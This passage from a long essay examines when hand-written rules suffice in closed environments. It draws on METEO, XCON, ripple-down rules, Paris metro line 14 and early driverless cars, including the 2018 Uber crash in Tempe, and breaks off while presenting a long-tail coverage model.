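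The same collection of bulletins shows roughly how closed the sublanguage was, with only about 10,000 different words. In a separate sample, 83 per cent of sentences appeared word for word in the training text, or 87 per cent if days, months and telephone numbers counted as interchangeable. So even after four million sentences, about one in eight sentences in the sample was new. A program that only looked up stored sentences would fail on these, but one with a grammar could translate them if the grammar covered their words and patterns.

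METEO tended to fail when the weather was dangerous, because forecasters then dropped their telegraphic style. Kittredge quotes a Winnipeg bulletin in which one sentence begins "Persons in or near this area should be on the lookout". The group could have extended the grammar to cover many such sentences, but the wording was so unpredictable that the program would have grown enormously, with no guarantee of good translations. Less than 1 per cent of a typical text fell outside the usual style, so it was cheaper to leave these sentences to translators. Thouin likewise thought that the grammar had reached "some kind of ceiling" and that rarer cases were not worth the effort.

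In 2005 people were still translating the weather alerts, because METEO could not, and the weather service wanted a faster method. Sentences from the alerts are too rare to affect METEO's coverage much, but they may matter more than all the routine forecasts, since people can die when a storm warning is late or garbled. Leaving the alerts to human translators avoided garbled warnings but caused some delay.

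Maintenance seems to have been light. For the first three years, translators looked for weaknesses in printouts of the French forecasts and asked for changes. Langlais and colleagues believed the system had changed little in the twenty years before their study, apart from updates to the dictionaries and computers. Thouin put the cost of computing at three or four Canadian cents a word. The translators benefited too. Before METEO, few had stayed in the weather section longer than six months, but by the time Thouin wrote, all but one had been there for at least two or three years.

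TAUM's next project was much less successful, although the group and its general approach were the same. AVIATION, begun in 1976, was meant to translate aircraft maintenance manuals, starting with those for hydraulic systems. These had an estimated vocabulary of 40,000 words and much harder grammar. *TAUM-AVIATION* (Isabelle and Bourbeau, 1985) discusses the instruction "Remove dust cap and drain plug", which could mean removing two parts or removing one and draining the other. The program resolved the ambiguity with a dictionary entry that said the verb "drain" could not take a plug as its object. Bar-Hillel thought a translator needed this kind of knowledge, and in this case the project's dictionary included it. But a linguist could need several months to write a thousand such entries, and in March 1981 the English dictionary had 4,054.

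In an independent test, a little over half of the text passed through AVIATION. Human revisers took at least twice as long to correct its output as to correct a translator's first draft. The total cost was about 18 cents a word, against 14.5 cents for human translation. The government stopped the funding and the group broke up. Kittredge notes that most of the failures were of types with known solutions, so the test did not show that writing rules for the manuals was impossible. But finishing them would have cost too much, and nobody could say how long it would take.

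Kittredge later suggested a way to judge whether a subject suits hand-written rules before writing them, by counting how many different words appear as a sample of its text grows. In one kind of agricultural market report, 5,000 words of text contained fewer than 200 different root words, and new ones were appearing more slowly. A register of foreign trademarks had more than 1,100 in the same length, and the count showed no sign of levelling off. He warned that vocabulary is only a rough guide. Counting the grammar rules that a growing sample requires would be better, but that means rewriting the grammar several times.

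### XCON and a catalogue that kept changing

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, sold its VAX computers as lists of components. Someone had to check that each order included everything the machine needed and work out where each part went. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, Digital tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program, first called R1 and later XCON, read an order, decided what to change so that the computer would work, and printed diagrams of how the components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980.

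That year R1 had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components, each with about eight properties. For example, if the current task was to install power supplies, a cabinet held a module without one, and the order contained an unused supply that fit, a rule might put that supply in the cabinet. Each action updated the program's description of the partly built computer, which could then satisfy the conditions of other rules. McDermott (1980) writes in *R1* that at each step the program "simply recognizes what to do". It seldom had to undo an arrangement, because the constraints between components usually determined the next step.

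McDermott listed the components and the constraints on combining them, so he did not have to list the possible orders. Even if customers could buy at most one of each component, 420 components would allow 2⁴²⁰ different orders, a number with 127 digits. A closed environment therefore doesn't require a table of every combination, like the one that Suwa and colleagues' checker built for ONCOCIN. A finite list of parts can be enough if people also know how the parts affect one another.

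According to a Middlesex University teaching summary, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated 25 million dollars a year. If accuracy means the share of orders without a mistake, 1,600 to 4,000 orders contained mistakes.

Keeping the rules up to date took the most work. Digital estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed every year. If the same share applied to the 772 rules of 1980, someone had to revise about 310 to 390 of them a year, more than one every working day. Without these revisions, the program would soon have been useless. If each piece of knowledge had the same 45 per cent chance of going out of date each year, only about 30 per cent (0.55²) would still be current after two years.

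The rules depended on one another, which made the work harder. A new disk drive might need only a new entry in the component database. But if it also needed a different cable, an engineer had to find every rule based on the old one, and changing any of those could affect the rules that fired after it. The effort of keeping the rules current and consistent became the most serious drawback of the approach. Digital evidently thought the effort worthwhile, since it had built a core set of configuration systems by the time Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* appeared in 1989.

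Digital designed most of this change itself, so it could know about a new component before any customer ordered it. Few organisations have that much control over the situations their programs must handle. XCON still needed constant revision because new products kept adding to the list it had to cover.

### Exceptions in a pathology laboratory

Changing an old rule is risky because the rule may have been giving the right answer in cases nobody remembers. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, working in Australia, proposed ripple-down rules, a method that leaves the old rules unchanged. When a rule fails, an expert adds the correction as an exception beneath it. The program stores the case that prompted each rule, and the new exception's condition must distinguish the new case from the one stored with the failed rule.

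Pathology laboratories took up the method. They measure substances in a patient's blood, and a pathologist adds a comment telling the referring doctor what the results mean. Thyroid tests can illustrate how a small set of rules might grow. The thyroid gland produces the hormone thyroxine. When there is too little thyroxine, the brain's pituitary gland releases more TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

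1. Anna has high TSH and low thyroxine. The program has no rules yet, so it makes no comment. The pathologist writes Rule 1: if TSH is high and thyroxine is low, comment "Suggests an underactive thyroid". The program stores Anna's case with the rule.
2. Ben has the same results, but he has taken thyroxine tablets for years. Rule 1 fires, although his doctor already knows about his thyroid and needs advice on the dose. The program lists the differences between Ben and Anna, and the pathologist picks the tablets as the condition for Rule 2, with the comment "Dose may be too low". Rule 2 applies only when Rule 1 has fired. Anna takes no tablets, so her comment stays the same.
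3. Clara has the same results and also takes tablets, but she started a week ago, and TSH needs several weeks to settle. Rule 2's comment could lead her doctor to raise the dose too early. The pathologist adds Rule 3 beneath Rule 2: if treatment began less than six weeks ago, comment "Too early to judge, repeat the test". Ben's comment stays the same.

A new case passes down this chain as long as the conditions hold, and the last rule to fire supplies the comment. If Rule 1's condition is false, the case moves to other rules at the top level, where the pathologist can add a rule for a pattern that none of them covers.

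The check protects only the stored cases. If an earlier patient whose case was not stored took thyroxine and Rule 1's comment was right, Rule 2 would change that comment without warning. The pathologist may also have to write the same rule twice. A patient with high TSH and normal thyroxine may need the six-week exception too, but Rule 3 applies only beneath Rule 2. *Ripple down rules* describes this restriction as the basis of the method, which uses knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it. McCarthy had objected to much the same restriction in rules like MYCIN's, but here it makes a new rule less likely to disturb older ones.

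The first large test was PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on chemical pathology reports. In nine months of operation it acquired more than 950 rules for thyroid tests, blood gases and other groups of tests, or about five per working day. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties and needed no programming skills. *Ripple down rules* calls the job of correcting wrong interpretations a "minor daily task". Researchers had built many other expert systems for pathology, but very few were used outside research.

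Beamtree (2023), which markets a commercial version called RippleDown, gives figures for over 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The laboratories used 185 sets of rules, and the software released 85.4 per cent of the reports without a pathologist's check. It held back the other 1.1 million or so because it did not recognise the pattern of results, or because a pathologist had written a rule to hold such cases for review. Like METEO's 80 per cent, the vendor's figure measures how often the program worked alone, not how often it was right.

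Ripple-down rules weaken argument A4, the case against writing more rules, because they greatly reduce conflicts between new and older rules. However, each exception still covers only a small group of patients, and an expert has to see a wrong comment before correcting it. This is acceptable in a laboratory where a pathologist reads many of the reports and a doctor can query the others. The method would suit trains poorly, because the error that reveals a missing rule could be a collision.

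### Proof on Paris metro line 14

Line 14 of the Paris metro, also known as Meteor, opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers developed its safety-critical control software with the B method, a way of proving a program correct while building it. The method starts with a mathematical model of what the software has to do. The model contains variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. Engineers then add detail in stages until they can translate the model into code. They prove that every operation preserves the invariant and that each more detailed version does only what the previous one permits.

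A simplified example has two trains on one track, with the track sections numbered in the direction of travel. Let $r$ be the section that contains the rear of the front train, and let $t$ be the target, the last section that the following train may enter. The invariant is $t < r$. One operation moves the target to a new section $n$, on condition that $n < r$. To show that the invariant still holds with $n$ in place of $t$, the engineers have to prove

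$$(t < r) \wedge (n < r) \Rightarrow (n < r)$$

which is obviously true. Now suppose that somebody wrote the condition as $n \le r$ by mistake. The statement to prove becomes

$$(t < r) \wedge (n \le r) \Rightarrow (n < r)$$

and it is false when $n = r$, where the following train may enter the occupied section. A tester would find the mistake only by trying that value. The attempt at a proof reveals it even if nobody thought of that value, because the proof has to hold for all of them.

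Another operation updates $r$ when the front train moves. The proof that the target stays behind $r$ works only if $r$ never decreases. If the front train can roll backwards, the engineers have to leave a margin between the trains or show that the brakes prevent rolling. The method therefore also makes people state assumptions they might otherwise have left unspoken.

For line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models, which they translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), nobody found a bug after the proofs were complete, either in testing or in operation, and the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) adds that the train control software first developed this way is still in use on the extended line. CLEARSY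 sells the tool used for the proofs, so it benefits from reporting their success, but it also quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, the metro's operator, who said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time". RATP's validation included tests as well as proofs.

The engineers could prove only some safety properties from the program alone. Boulanger's *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* gives two examples. One is that a train may have a target only if it carries the control equipment, is in automatic mode and has been located by the system. These are all values inside the program, so a proof about the program can establish that the rule holds. The other is that the computed locations of the trains must match their actual locations on the line. A proof about the program alone can't establish this, because the match also depends on the sensors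 and trackside equipment.

In the two-train example, the proof is about the computed value of $r$. If the rear of the front train is actually one section further back than computed, the program can satisfy the invariant and still allow a collision. The engineers therefore have to ensure that any error in $r$ places the rear further back than it actually is.

The model in the example also contains only trains. It has no variable for a passenger who has fallen onto the track, just as the table for the six junction rules had no column for a police officer. The designers of line 14 dealt with this gap mostly by physical means. The line runs in a tunnel, and doors along the platform edges open only when a train is standing behind them, so it is reasonable to assume that only trains are on the track. If someone forces a door or leaves a tool in the tunnel, the software may still behave exactly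 as proved, but the proof no longer guarantees safety.

### Four conditions of a closed environment

The four cases suggest conditions that make an environment closed. Much of the dispute about driverless cars is over how many of those conditions a road can meet.

- People can list the situations that occur, or at least the things involved and the ways they interact.
- Barriers or checks keep strangers out, meaning anything that is not on the list.
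- The operator controls change and can revise the rules before something new arrives.
- A safe fallback always exists, and there is time to use it.

| | Situations can be listed | Strangers stay out | Operator controls change | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEO | For routine forecasts, but not for warnings | No, though METEO rejected most of them | No, forecasters chose their own words | Yes, a translator, with some delay |
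| XCON | Yes, until the catalogue changed | Yes, customers ordered from the catalogue | Yes, but changes never stopped | Usually, staff could correct an order |
| Ripple-down rules | No | No, a patient may have any disease | No | Yes, if the program held the report back |
| Line 14 | Yes | Yes, apart from break-ins and faults | Yes | Nearly always, by stopping the train |

Only line 14 comes close to meeting all four conditions. The laboratories reliably met just one, yet their rules were useful for years. A report can wait an hour for a pathologist, so it does little harm if the rules fail to recognise one in seven. A metro train that needed a person's help at one station in seven would gain little from being driverless. The environment doesn't have to be very closed if people can take over easily and in time, but otherwise the system has to rely almost entirely on the first three conditions.

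A fallback is also useless if nothing triggers it, as with MYCIN and cholera. On line 14, the software can stop the trains when it can no longer locate one. But stopping isn't always the safest response. A train that catches fire in a tunnel should normally continue to the next station, where passengers can get out. The designers can foresee a fire on a train, so they can write a rule for it.

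## Is a road a closed system? The first driverless cars, 2004 to 2018

A road has some of the order of a railway. Highway authorities paint standard lanes and put up standard signs, the law limits what drivers may do, and no vehicle leaves the ground. If this order leaves few enough kinds of situation, rules could drive a car much as they drive a train on line 14. This is step B4 of the case for hand-written rules, and it rests on five claims:

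- Lanes, signs and markings follow published standards, so programmers can list them.
- At any point on the road, the law permits only a few moves.
- A car moves in a plane, so its planner has to choose only a path and a speed.
- A car that meets something its rules don't cover can stop.
- The operator can choose the roads, hours and weather in which its cars drive.

Standards make the permanent parts of a road easy to list, but they don't cover everything people put there later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, describes leaving his garage in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and finding construction work across the street he wanted to turn into. A small orange "No Entry" sign stood about a foot off the ground. A metro operator decides when to dig up its own track, but a city can close a street without a taxi company's permission. So a road doesn't meet the condition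 that the operator controls changes to the environment.

The same incident shows a limit of the legal code. Brooks had reached the end of a one-way street, and the only legal turn was into the blocked street. His only legal option was to stay where he was, so he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. A car programmed to always obey traffic law would wait until the work was finished, and so would any driverless car that came up behind it. People can also break the law, so it can't keep strangers out the way a platform door can.

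The claim about motion concerns only the planner's outputs, not its inputs. A judge who can say only "guilty" or "not guilty" still has to understand each case. Simple motion does help with broad rules, such as the one that stops a car short of a fallen sofa, because the car needs to know only the sofa's position and size.

A driverless car doesn't always have a safe fallback, because stopping works well on a quiet street but badly in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of a fire engine.

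The claim that an operator can choose where to drive is the best of the five, because it doesn't depend on what roads in general are like. An operator that can't list everything that happens in a city may still find a few streets where the list is short. The first big contest for driverless cars in traffic went further and used streets that its organisers controlled.

### State machines in a mock town

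DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a 150-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004. Beeson (2008) records that no team got further than 8 miles and five teams finished the following year's race. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) explains that the desert course had no moving obstacles. DARPA added traffic for the Urban Challenge of November 2007. According to MIT's *Making self-driving vehicles a reality*, DARPA challenged 89 teams to build a car that could cover 60 miles in under six hours, and six cars finished. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe entered by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, won.

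*Street smarts for Boss* calls the setting a "simplified urban environment" of roads, intersections and parking lots. Each team received a digital street map, according to Montemerlo (2008), a paper on Stanford's car, Junior. Professional drivers supplied much of the other traffic. DARPA left out pedestrians and traffic lights, so no car could encounter Turing's faulty light or a police officer overruling a red one. The course therefore came much closer than a city to meeting the conditions of a closed environment, although the other cars could still move freely.

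Because the challenge left out so much, the list of situations was short. In *Tartan Racing*, Urmson reduced the challenge to three main behaviours: driving on roads, handling intersections and manoeuvring in zones. *Autonomous driving in urban environments* describes three layers in Boss's planning. The mission layer chose the streets. The behavioural layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at an intersection, and handled recovery from errors. The motion layer steered the car around obstacles.

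Other teams, including Caltech's and Ohio State's, used a finite state machine for decisions like those of Boss's behavioural layer. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states. Each state has its own rules, and the machine moves to another state when a specified condition is met. The example below handles a four-way stop, an American junction where every driver has to stop and cars leave in the order they arrived.

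| State | What the car does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Follow lane | Keeps to its lane at a safe distance | To Approach, when the map shows a stop line within 30 metres |
| Approach | Brakes for the line | To Wait, once it has stopped and stored a list of the cars already waiting |
| Wait | Stands still | To Cross, when every car on the list has gone and the junction is clear. To Recover, if nothing moves for 15 seconds |
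| Cross | Drives to the exit lane | To Follow lane, on reaching it |
| Recover | Edges forward and gives way to anything that moves | To Cross, if nothing else moves |

The six rules for Turing's junction had no memory, so a car at a faulty light would stay there until an engineer came. This machine stores which cars arrived first and how long it has waited. If a car on its list has broken down, Recover gets traffic moving again once the 15 seconds run out.

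However, the car applies only the rules of its current state, so the machine has to be in the right one. *Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment*, which describes Caltech's entry, also makes the point that a car has to recognise its situation before it can apply the correct traffic rules. A transition that the car needs may also be missing. Five states allow 20 transitions, but the example has only six, because the author assumed that the car would never need the other 14. For instance, no transition leads from Cross to Recover, so if a lorry blocks the exit after the car has entered the junction, the car has no rule for getting out.

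A collision between two of the finishers, from MIT and Cornell, shows a similar gap. Cornell's car had stopped short of an intersection. MIT's car drove around it and was pulling back in when Cornell's started to move, and the two collided at low speed. A rule for passing an obstacle assumes that the obstacle will stay still, so a car that keeps stopping and starting needs the rule for traffic, which assumes that other cars may move. Both teams had prepared for other cars and for obstacles, but MIT's software had trouble recognising slow vehicles as vehicles, so it drove around Cornell's car as if it were a fixed object.

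So hand-written rules could handle 60 miles of traffic on a course arranged for them. Dreyfus's objection to micro-worlds applies to any inference that they could also handle a real city.

### Thirty-seven kinds of crash

Crash statistics provide the best figure for the view that driving involves few kinds of situation. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), written for the American road-safety agency, sorted police-reported crashes involving at least one car, van or other light vehicle into 37 scenarios. Each scenario was defined by how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent. There were an estimated 5,942,000 such crashes in 2004. One scenario was "other", and the remaining 36 covered about 99.4 per cent of the crashes. The five most common accounted for 45 per cent.

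The remaining 0.6 per cent amounts to about 36,000 crashes a year, but the breadth of the 36 named scenarios is a more serious problem. An earlier government list had separate entries for a car going straight ahead when a pedestrian was crossing the road, darting into it, playing or working in it, or walking along it. The 2007 list has one entry for pedestrian crashes in which the vehicle was not turning, changing lanes or making a similar manoeuvre. General Motors had likewise begun with 100 scenarios and merged them into 44. The number of scenarios depends on how finely the analyst divides the crashes, and even a short list can cover every crash if its entries are broad enough.

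Broad categories would be enough if each had one correct response. The GM list, which Najm and colleagues reprint, suggests that some nearly do. It includes causes as well as movements, and many of its entries are rear-end crashes. In some, the driver behind was reaching for something on the floor, missed the brake pedal, or was watching the cross traffic when the car ahead started to pull out and stopped again. In others, an old car's brakes failed, the road was slick, or blowing snow hid the brake lights ahead. A program doesn't need a rule for each of these, because it can avoid nearly all of them by keeping enough distance for the state of the road, as long as the car's brakes and sensors work.

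Two other entries are harder. In "Wave to Go", a driver stops to leave a gap and waves another car out of a driveway, and a third driver, unaware of this, hits that car. In "Wrong Driveway", a driver sees an approaching car signal right, assumes it will turn into the driveway, and pulls out in front of it, but the other driver was signalling for the next intersection. Both involve the same movements as ordinary turning crashes. But the right response depends on what a wave or an indicator means in that place and whether the person giving the signal can see the whole road, which a short list of movements doesn't include.

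The typology also includes only situations in which someone crashed, and in 2004 the drivers were people. Situations that people handle well hardly appear in the data, however often they occur. Drivers follow a police officer's hand signals every day without crashing, so nothing in the 37 scenarios would remind a programmer to provide for officers. GM did include an entry called "New" for crashes that might not have happened without some new safety technology.

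Frequency can also be a poor guide to which scenarios developers should address first, because the more common crashes may be less harmful. Running into a stopped vehicle was the most common scenario, with 975,000 crashes that resulted in the loss of 240,000 years of healthy life. Drivers lost control without a prior manoeuvre in 529,000 crashes, but these resulted in the loss of 478,000 years, or about 0.9 years per crash compared with 0.25.

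### Fixed routes and geofences

An operator doesn't have to handle every road where those six million crashes occurred. It can limit its cars to an operational design domain, a term American federal policy has used since 2016. A geofence uses satellite positioning to set the domain's geographic boundary, which the car may not cross. A fixed route is narrower still, because the car drives itself only along roads the operator has already mapped in detail.

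Two members of MIT's Urban Challenge team, Sertac Karaman and Albert Huang, later co-founded Optimus Ride, a company based on this idea. Its vehicles drove at about 25 miles an hour in places such as housing developments and industrial parks. Karaman argued that a car that drives 10,000 miles in a small community passes the same intersection hundreds of times and can learn how people behave there, whereas one that drives the same distance around the country passes each place once. On a fixed site, engineers can also deal with each oddity once. At one site, according to MIT Technology Review, the company had to train its software to ignore the tall, thin rods a developer had put beside the road to guide snowploughs.

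But a geofence did not remove the need for judgement. The company had programmed its cars never to cross a double yellow line. When the magazine's reporter rode in one in Boston, it came up behind a car stopped in its lane with its blinkers on, and waited until that car moved. A test driver sat at the wheel throughout, so the service was weak evidence of what the software could do alone.

A geofence limits where the car can drive, but unlike the tunnel and platform doors of line 14, it doesn't keep others out. Optimus Ride's Boston site had city buses, commercial trucks, pedestrians and seagulls. A company that drives the same streets many times learns about the streets and the people who regularly use them, but much less about what a stranger may do.

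### Tempe, March 2018

Uber tested its driverless cars in Tempe, Arizona, on fixed routes. One route was an 11.2-mile loop, according to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The software could start driving only on a mapped route. Uber also excluded highways, heavy rain, snow and speeds above 45 miles an hour, but it relied on the operator in the car to check conditions such as the weather. It allowed testing in the dark. By March 2018, its fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times.

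At 9:58 in the evening on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road on that route. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. An Uber test car was approaching from her right at nearly 45 miles an hour. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
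| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
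| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the left side of the road to the right the whole time, but two rules prevented the software from predicting this. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. When she kept a label long enough for the software to predict her movement, the software assumed the typical goal for that label. None of her labels had crossing the road as a goal, and the goal for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane.

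The label "pedestrian" might not have helped much either. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's rules thus assumed that people cross at crosswalks, which was a poor assumption on this road. In June, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along about 150 metres of it, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

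To stop before reaching Herzberg, Uber's car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. From 44.7 miles an hour (20 metres a second), the car would travel about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds the brakes took to reach full strength, then another 16 metres before stopping. From 25 miles an hour, Optimus Ride's speed, the same brakes would need only about 16 metres in total.

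The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. In such cases, Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the software could brake at its maximum only if that would still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. It therefore planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alarm. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

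A simpler system might have saved Herzberg. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed of impact to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results are probably optimistic.

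The crash was easy to foresee, although Uber's rules did not provide for it and it is sometimes cited as an edge case. It seems to fit entry 12 of the 2007 typology, a pedestrian crash without a prior vehicle manoeuvre. So it is weak evidence that nobody can list the situations on a road, and better evidence that a listed situation may still lack a good rule and that 50,000 trips may not reveal a bad one. The NTSB also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture, and a more careful company might well have found the fault.

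Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber made this claim about a case it already knew in detail. The claim suggests that the fault was easy to repair, but it doesn't show how many similar faults remained.

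### Training the bystanders

Another way to make a road a closed system is to change how people behave on it. Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive who sat on the board of the driverless-car company Drive.ai, proposed this in a 2018 interview with The Verge. Asked about a pedestrian on a pogo stick, he said many driverless systems could handle one on a crosswalk, but that bouncing along the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said companies should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve the pogo-stick problem.

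Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, refused to believe that Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". He objected that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, and now everyone else would have to be trained to accommodate them. He argued that if governments could make people behave safely by asking, they could already prevent the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads, starting with those caused by drunk drivers. He also pointed out that driverless trains don't depend on good behaviour, because glass walls and separate tracks keep people away from them. When a reader mentioned London's Docklands Light Railway, which has open platforms, Brooks replied that a member of staff on each train controls the doors.

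Brooks was a little unfair to Ng. Roads already depend on people being lawful, since anyone who drives through a green light relies on the cross traffic to stop, and Ng didn't say that a request would be enough. But the road in Tempe shows that a request may achieve little. Before the crash, four signs in the central reservation prohibited crossing there and told people to use the crosswalk, but the reservation also had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. After the crash, the city added more signs and replaced the path with rocks that were hard to walk on. Replacing the path is closer to what railways do, because it makes crossing difficult even for someone who ignores the signs.

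### Does driving need general intelligence?

Brooks's own examples suggest that better-behaved bystanders would not be enough. His neighbourhood has narrow one-way streets with parked cars on both sides, so one stopped vehicle blocks the way. A driver behind it has to work out why. A delivery van will probably not stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait and follow it. A rubbish truck will stop every few yards, so the driver should take the first side street. A plumber may move if the driver sounds the horn, and someone texting may need only a gentle toot. But if a carer is helping a frail person out of a car, any use of the horn is rude and distressing.

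A planner could represent all five cases as "stationary vehicle ahead, no room to pass", yet the best response differs. A programmer could add a rule for each if the perception system could tell them apart. The stakes are mostly low here too, because a car that always waited silently would annoy people but not hurt them.

Police officers raise harder problems. A car should obey an officer who directs it on to the pavement to get around an obstacle, but probably not a delivery driver who makes the same gesture while blocking the road. An officer clearing a jam may point out in a few seconds which car goes first, second and third. Brooks suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human" to handle all such cases appropriately.

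*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* is an internet forum post about whether unrestricted driving requires artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its author accepts that existing systems can work in constrained urban areas. On arbitrary roads, however, people might box a car in, pretend to be road workers to rob it, or stand in front of it to delay it. The car might also encounter sinkholes, landslides and eroded verges. The author argues that in such cases a car that only follows rules would be much worse than a person at avoiding delay and damage.

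Some of these examples don't support that conclusion. A human driver can't get past someone who insists on standing in front of the car either, and a more intelligent car still couldn't see through a camera covered in paint. The fake road worker is a better example, because a person might notice that the uniform is wrong or that no work is going on.

Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, answered this view in the comments on Brooks's essay. He argued that companies would record every strange event their cars met, recreate it in a simulator, and test each new version of the software on a thousand variations of it. The number of situations that caused problems would fall but not reach zero, and might level off as new ones arose. For the rest, the car could call a control centre, where a person would look through its cameras and decide what to do. Companies could also keep empty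 cars off roads that often caused trouble. He thought the cars could be deployed once the remaining problems were few enough, since human drivers fail in strange situations too.

On this view, some situations need human intelligence, but it doesn't have to be in the car. Suppose a car needs help once in ten hours of driving and each request takes three minutes. One remote assistant could serve up to 200 cars, if no two requests came at the same time. Brooks gave a similar example from the port of Singapore. An AI planner, which he called "the ultimate blocks world", decided where each container should go, while people using cameras controlled the cranes for the last few metres.

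Brooks replied that he and Templeton mostly agreed and that his point was about time. The people building the simulators had told him the long tail would take a long time to fill out. He also said that nobody could avoid the difficult roads in his neighbourhood, where he thought driverless cars might be thirty years away. Driverless taxis have since started operating in several American cities, which is evidence against the strong claim that any useful city driving needs human-level intelligence. This is not evidence about unrestricted driving, because the operators chose those cities and have people on call.

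Remote help also works only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait for an answer. A car stuck behind a rubbish truck can do both. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late even for the person in the driver's seat who was supposed to help.

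## Estimating how many situations remain unseen

Brad Templeton's plan was to keep fixing a driverless car's software until few enough problems remained. The computer scientist Hector Levesque calls this an engineering strategy in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from his book. Designers handle the most common cases, then the slightly less common ones, and stop when the system can handle, say, 99.9 per cent of cases. Levesque accepts that the strategy often works. Engineers strengthen bridges this way, and children learn to walk on hard floors before they try sand and ice. But it can fail on a long tail, because designers who start with the common cases may never reach the rare ones.

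### How quickly the tail thins out

A simple model shows when the strategy works. Rank the kinds of situation from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the share of encounters belonging to the $k$th kind is

$$p(k) = \frac{1/k^s}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/j^s}$$

where $N$ is the number of kinds and $s$ controls how quickly they become rare. With $s = 1$, the tenth kind occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. With $s = 2$, it occurs a hundredth as often. Suppose also that each rule handles one kind correctly, and that the authors start with the most common kinds. Their coverage is then as follows.

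| Rules written | $s = 1$, a million kinds | $s = 2$, a million kinds | $s = 1$, a thousand kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 99.4% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.994% | – |
| Rules needed for 99.9% | about 986,000 | about 600 | 993 |

In the first column, every tenfold increase in the number of rules adds about 16 percentage points of coverage. The thousandth rule handles one encounter in 14,400, and the hundred-thousandth handles one in 1.44 million. Reaching 99.9 per cent coverage requires writing nearly the whole list. In the second column, the share of encounters left uncovered falls to about 0.6, 0.06 and 0.006 per cent.

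Both columns have a million kinds of situation, so a long list alone doesn't make hand-written rules inadequate. With $s = 2$, a thousand rules would cover 99.94 per cent of encounters even if the list were infinite. Anyone who thinks that more rules will never suffice has to assume both a long list and a tail that thins out slowly. Rules could suffice if the tail thins out quickly, or if the operator has shortened the list, as in the third column.

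A defender of rules can also reject the assumption that each rule handles only one kind of situation. Suppose a broad rule, like the one that stops a car short of anything in its path, handles one kind in ten, spread evenly down the list. It would remove about a tenth of the encounters still unhandled, even if the tail thins out slowly. If 44 such rules each handled an independently chosen random tenth of the kinds, they would leave only about 1 per cent of encounters unhandled ($0.9^{44}$). So the sceptic has to assume that broad rules are scarce or have too many harmful exceptions.

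### Kinds seen only once

Nobody can look up $s$ or $N$ for a city's streets, but a log of encounters can show how much of the tail is still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate takes its name from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. As Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, write it, the share of encounters that belong to unseen kinds is approximately

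$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

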